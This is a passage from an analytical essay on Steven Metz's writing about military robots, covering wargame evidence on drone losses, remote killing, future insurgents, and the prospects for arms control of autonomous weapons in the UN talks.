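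The dissertation also included a test of Russian public opinion, in which robotic technology made no significant difference to support for a military intervention. Together with the American survey, this suggests that public opinion may be a minor part of the temptation. For deterrence, the author recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and to make mobilising cheaper, rather than to make fighting cheaper. That partly supports Metz, since easier deployment is one of the effects he expected from robots.

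### Evidence on containing a crisis

The best evidence for crisis containment comes from *Wargame of Drones* (2022), in which Lin-Greenberg ran seven short wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board. Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random and kept the rest of the scenario the same.

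All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. The discussions also suggest that the kind of loss affected the teams' choices. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed, and a player on that team joked about sending Katunia a bill. A player on a team that had lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

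Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. He also points to two real incidents in 2015. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

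These results support Metz on crisis containment, with some limits. Every player responded to a script, so no opponent could strike back. The drones were unarmed and had remote pilots, so the games could not produce the machine-speed escalation that appeared in RAND's. The results show that people may stay calm over a lost machine when they have time to talk about it.

The results are less encouraging for deterrence. Players who had lost a drone worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and some proposed fighter escorts or threatened to use force next time. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players could be more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected no retaliation. Metz mentioned deterrence and crisis containment together, as if robots would help with both for the same reason, but enemies have less reason to leave a robot alone if its government can easily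 overlook the loss.

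## Metz since 2016 on military robots, command from a distance and arms control

In *Revolutionary Change Is Coming to Strategic Leadership*, a short essay published by the Strategic Studies Institute in December 2017, Metz (2017) turned from robots to the senior officers who would command them. Most of the essay concerns politics and information, but one paragraph near the end discusses robots. In it, Metz wrote that future American units may deploy "with few or even no humans", under the control of people far away.

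He added that algorithms written in advance, rather than people acting in real time, might control the machines. He had argued in 2014 that armed forces would have to write such algorithms, but in 2017 he mentioned them only in passing and did not return to the question of whether a person should approve each shot.

Metz concluded that commanders would have less need to manage fear and preserve discipline, something he and Kievit had only suspected in 1995. He is surely right about fear, at least for operators far from the fighting. He is less convincing on discipline, because it includes obeying the rules about whom to shoot, and an operator with a missile needs to do that as much as an infantryman does.

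### Killing from a distance

Metz asked, but did not answer, whether someone controlling a machine from thousands of miles away would be more or less likely to use deadly force than someone who can see the enemy.

Some evidence suggests that distance makes it easier to hurt people. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another man what they believed were electric shocks. When the man was in the next room, 65% of the volunteers went up to the highest voltage. The share fell to 40% when he sat in the same room, and to 30% when they had to hold his hand against a metal plate.

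But a drone operator, unlike a volunteer who cannot see the victim, may watch the same person on camera for hours, which is more than an artillery crew sees. He is also in no danger, so he has no need to shoot in self-defence.

Safety does not always make operators patient, however. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada watched a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for more than three hours and reported that it carried armed men. American helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. An American investigation criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional. The crew was safe, but American soldiers were near the convoy, and concern for them created much the same urgency as personal danger would have.

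Metz's question applies only to weapons with a remote operator. When an algorithm controls whether a weapon fires, the people who wrote it and approved its use may have finished their work months earlier and never see the person it kills. If distance weakens the reluctance to kill, the effect should be strongest for them. But people who write a rule in a quiet office may make it stricter than a frightened soldier would. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much they know about where the weapon will operate.

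### Advice to a president

Metz also asked whether senior officers should give political leaders different advice when they know that no Americans in the deployed unit will die, and again left the question open. His 2014 essay was about how robots would weaken the "firebreak" against a president's use of force, while this question concerns the president's advisers.

It seems clear that an officer who expects fewer American deaths has to report that, even if he fears the president will then choose war too easily. But he should also describe the other risks, including the danger to civilians and the ways an enemy might retaliate. Elsewhere in the essay, Metz imagines a future enemy attacking the families of deployed troops. If the troops operate robots from bases in the United States, they and their families may be the easiest Americans for that enemy to reach. An estimate of deaths in the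 deployed unit alone would leave out this risk.

Officers may also rely on AI for the advice itself. Erskine and Miller consider the possibility of AI systems being used in decisions about whether to go to war. A general might then present a casualty estimate that he cannot fully explain. Metz did not raise this possibility in 2017.

Another prediction in the essay conflicts with Metz's 2014 view, when he expected robots to make it easier for a president to keep a force in the field for a long time. By 2017 he thought party hostility would make operations lasting through several administrations "nearly impossible", because each new president might reverse the last one's policies. Officers might therefore recommend a worse option that they could finish within one presidential term. Robots would not prevent such reversals, though a new president might have less reason to end a war that kills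 few Americans.

The war in Afghanistan counts against the 2017 prediction. By 2017 the war had already passed from a Republican president to a Democrat and back to a Republican, who sent more troops that year. Drone strikes against terrorists also continued under presidents of both parties. The quagmires Metz feared in 2014 therefore remain a serious possibility.

### Insurgents with commercial technology

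Metz left the Strategic Studies Institute in 2020 and taught elsewhere in the War College until 2024, according to RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, where he is now an adjunct fellow. He is writing a book on the future of insurgency. His recent work has been mainly about that subject, and AI is only a small part of it.

In *Why America Will Face Even Deadlier Insurgents in the Future*, Metz (2019) predicted that the United States would one day help another ally against an insurgency, even though it tends to regret such wars. He warned that the insurgents would be very different from those of the past. In *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, Metz (2024) predicted that they would form loose networks, partly because governments using AI to gather intelligence could easily find a central headquarters.

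He illustrated this with an imaginary country, "Nation A", in 2028. Young people who feel shut out of power use deepfakes, realistic video or audio made with AI, to invent a committee of charismatic leaders whom the police can never arrest. The rebels carry out a few bombings and assassinations remotely, with technology bought on the open market, and parcel companies deliver their supplies. Hackers abroad join in without any formal link to the movement. The government is never defeated in battle, but the damage mounts until it gives in. The rebels do the faking in this scenario, whereas American agencies did it in Metz and Kievit's 1994 scenario.

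Metz does not say whether any of the rebels' remote weapons choose their own targets, but he says commercial technology will matter more to such groups than manufactured arms. That complicates arms control, because a treaty between governments does not bind insurgents, and the parts they need have many peaceful uses.

### Metz's silence on arms control

Metz takes no position on arms control for autonomous weapons in his 2014 and 2017 essays or in the 2024 article. He came closest in 2000, when he raised questions about controlling the spread of military robots but did not answer them. RSIS credits him with more than 400 publications, including a weekly column that ran for seven years, so he may have addressed the subject elsewhere.

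*The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*, published by E-International Relations, places Metz among the writers who celebrated American military technology in the 1990s and early 2000s. It quotes his line about tiny killer robots as something he looked forward to. That is a fair reading of the line, but it leaves out the misgivings elsewhere in his article. The paper also traces one of the earliest calls for regulation to a 1984 *Newsweek* article, well before Metz wrote.

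### The argument that robotic war is inevitable

In a January 2014 report, the American defence analysts Robert Work and Shawn Brimley made a prominent case for embracing military robots. They argued that a shift to warfare centred on uncrewed and autonomous systems had already begun. Work became deputy secretary of defense a few months later. World Politics Review's *Crossing the Rubicon* explains that the two analysts drew on the 1990s debate about military revolutions. They thought the change was inevitable because private companies would drive it, and that the United States had to master the technology before its enemies did. Metz also expected private innovation to give enemies robots, but that does not mean he accepted the rest of their argument.

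Opponents of autonomous weapons include the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations modelled on the movements against land mines and cluster munitions. In 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, asked governments to suspend work on weapons that could kill without human control until they had agreed on rules.

Work and Brimley give good reason to think the technology will spread. Companies will go on making cheaper cameras, better chips and software that recognises objects, whatever armies want. But an army still has to decide whether to let a machine choose people to kill. Private companies also make toxic chemicals in enormous quantities, yet more than 190 states have joined the treaty banning chemical weapons.

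The theory of military revolutions doesn't have to lead to Work and Brimley's conclusion. *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs* (2015), published by the American think tank FPRI, accepted that robots and cyber weapons would permanently change war. It argued that the United States, as the leader in these technologies, had a special opportunity to prevent the worst results if it quickly organised an international effort. That opportunity has since shrunk because China, Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and Iran all build military drones in large numbers, so American restraint alone would now achieve less.

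### Why limits might work

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, because it shows that states can forbid one use of a common technology while keeping the others. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The agreement did not cover other lasers, which armies still use to measure distances and guide bombs.

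A similar approach could work for autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable. It would limit what other autonomous weapons could target, and where and for how long they could operate. A ship could still use them to defend itself against missiles. In 2014 Metz raised a similar distinction between robot and human targets.

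Governments also have selfish reasons to agree. None wants a malfunctioning machine to start a war, and an army that gives up these weapons is safer if its opponents do the same. Such an agreement need not be perfect. More than 190 states kept the chemical weapons ban even after Syria joined it and then used chemical weapons.

### Why limits might fail

The greatest difficulty is checking whether states comply. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the difference between a remotely operated weapon and an autonomous one may lie entirely in its software. If a small attack drone can already follow a truck that its pilot selects on a screen, a software update could let the drone select the truck without the pilot, and an inspector looking at the aircraft would see no change. An army could keep the update ready and install it on the first day of a war.

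As a partial remedy, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each state keep secure records of the human decision behind every attack. Inspectors could examine these records after a suspicious incident. This might discourage casual cheating, but a government fighting for survival would be unlikely to hand over its records. The method would also be better at detecting past violations than at preventing a sudden one.

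States also tend to abandon limits that put them at too great a disadvantage in battle. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before getting the ship's crew and passengers to safety. Following this rule usually meant surfacing and giving up the concealment that made a submarine useful. The rule collapsed in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

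Whether autonomous weapons are more like submarines or blinding lasers depends on how much armies would lose by keeping a person in control. The war in Ukraine suggests the loss can be large. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has an advantage. But armies would keep much of that advantage under a rule that a person must choose the target before the link fails.

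A ban on all autonomous weapons therefore looks unrealistic, because armies already depend on some of them for defence. A ban on weapons that choose human targets is more plausible, though states would have to accept weak verification. It would probably hold best in long occupations and peacekeeping missions, where soldiers usually have time to decide, and worst in a war between major powers. Insurgents like those in Metz's scenario would ignore it, but that is a poor reason for governments to reject it, since treaties against chemical weapons restrain armies even though they don't stop terrorists from making such weapons.

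### The UN talks

Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states also used to ban blinding lasers. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argued for a ban when the treaty's members had held three informal meetings of experts but had not yet decided on a formal group. They created the group at the end of 2016, and it began work the next year.

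The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2019 it endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Its members could not agree whether to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they told the group to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group must report by a review conference in November 2026. The draft would forbid some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from that text.

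The main military powers have been less willing. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the group to finish the draft with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution two years earlier. It is unclear what the review conference decided in November 2026.

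If the Geneva talks fail, supporters could negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or on their own, as governments did for land mines and cluster munitions. Either route could produce a stronger text more quickly. But Russia and the United States could refuse to join, as they did with the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, leaving the new treaty without two of the states most able to build the weapons.
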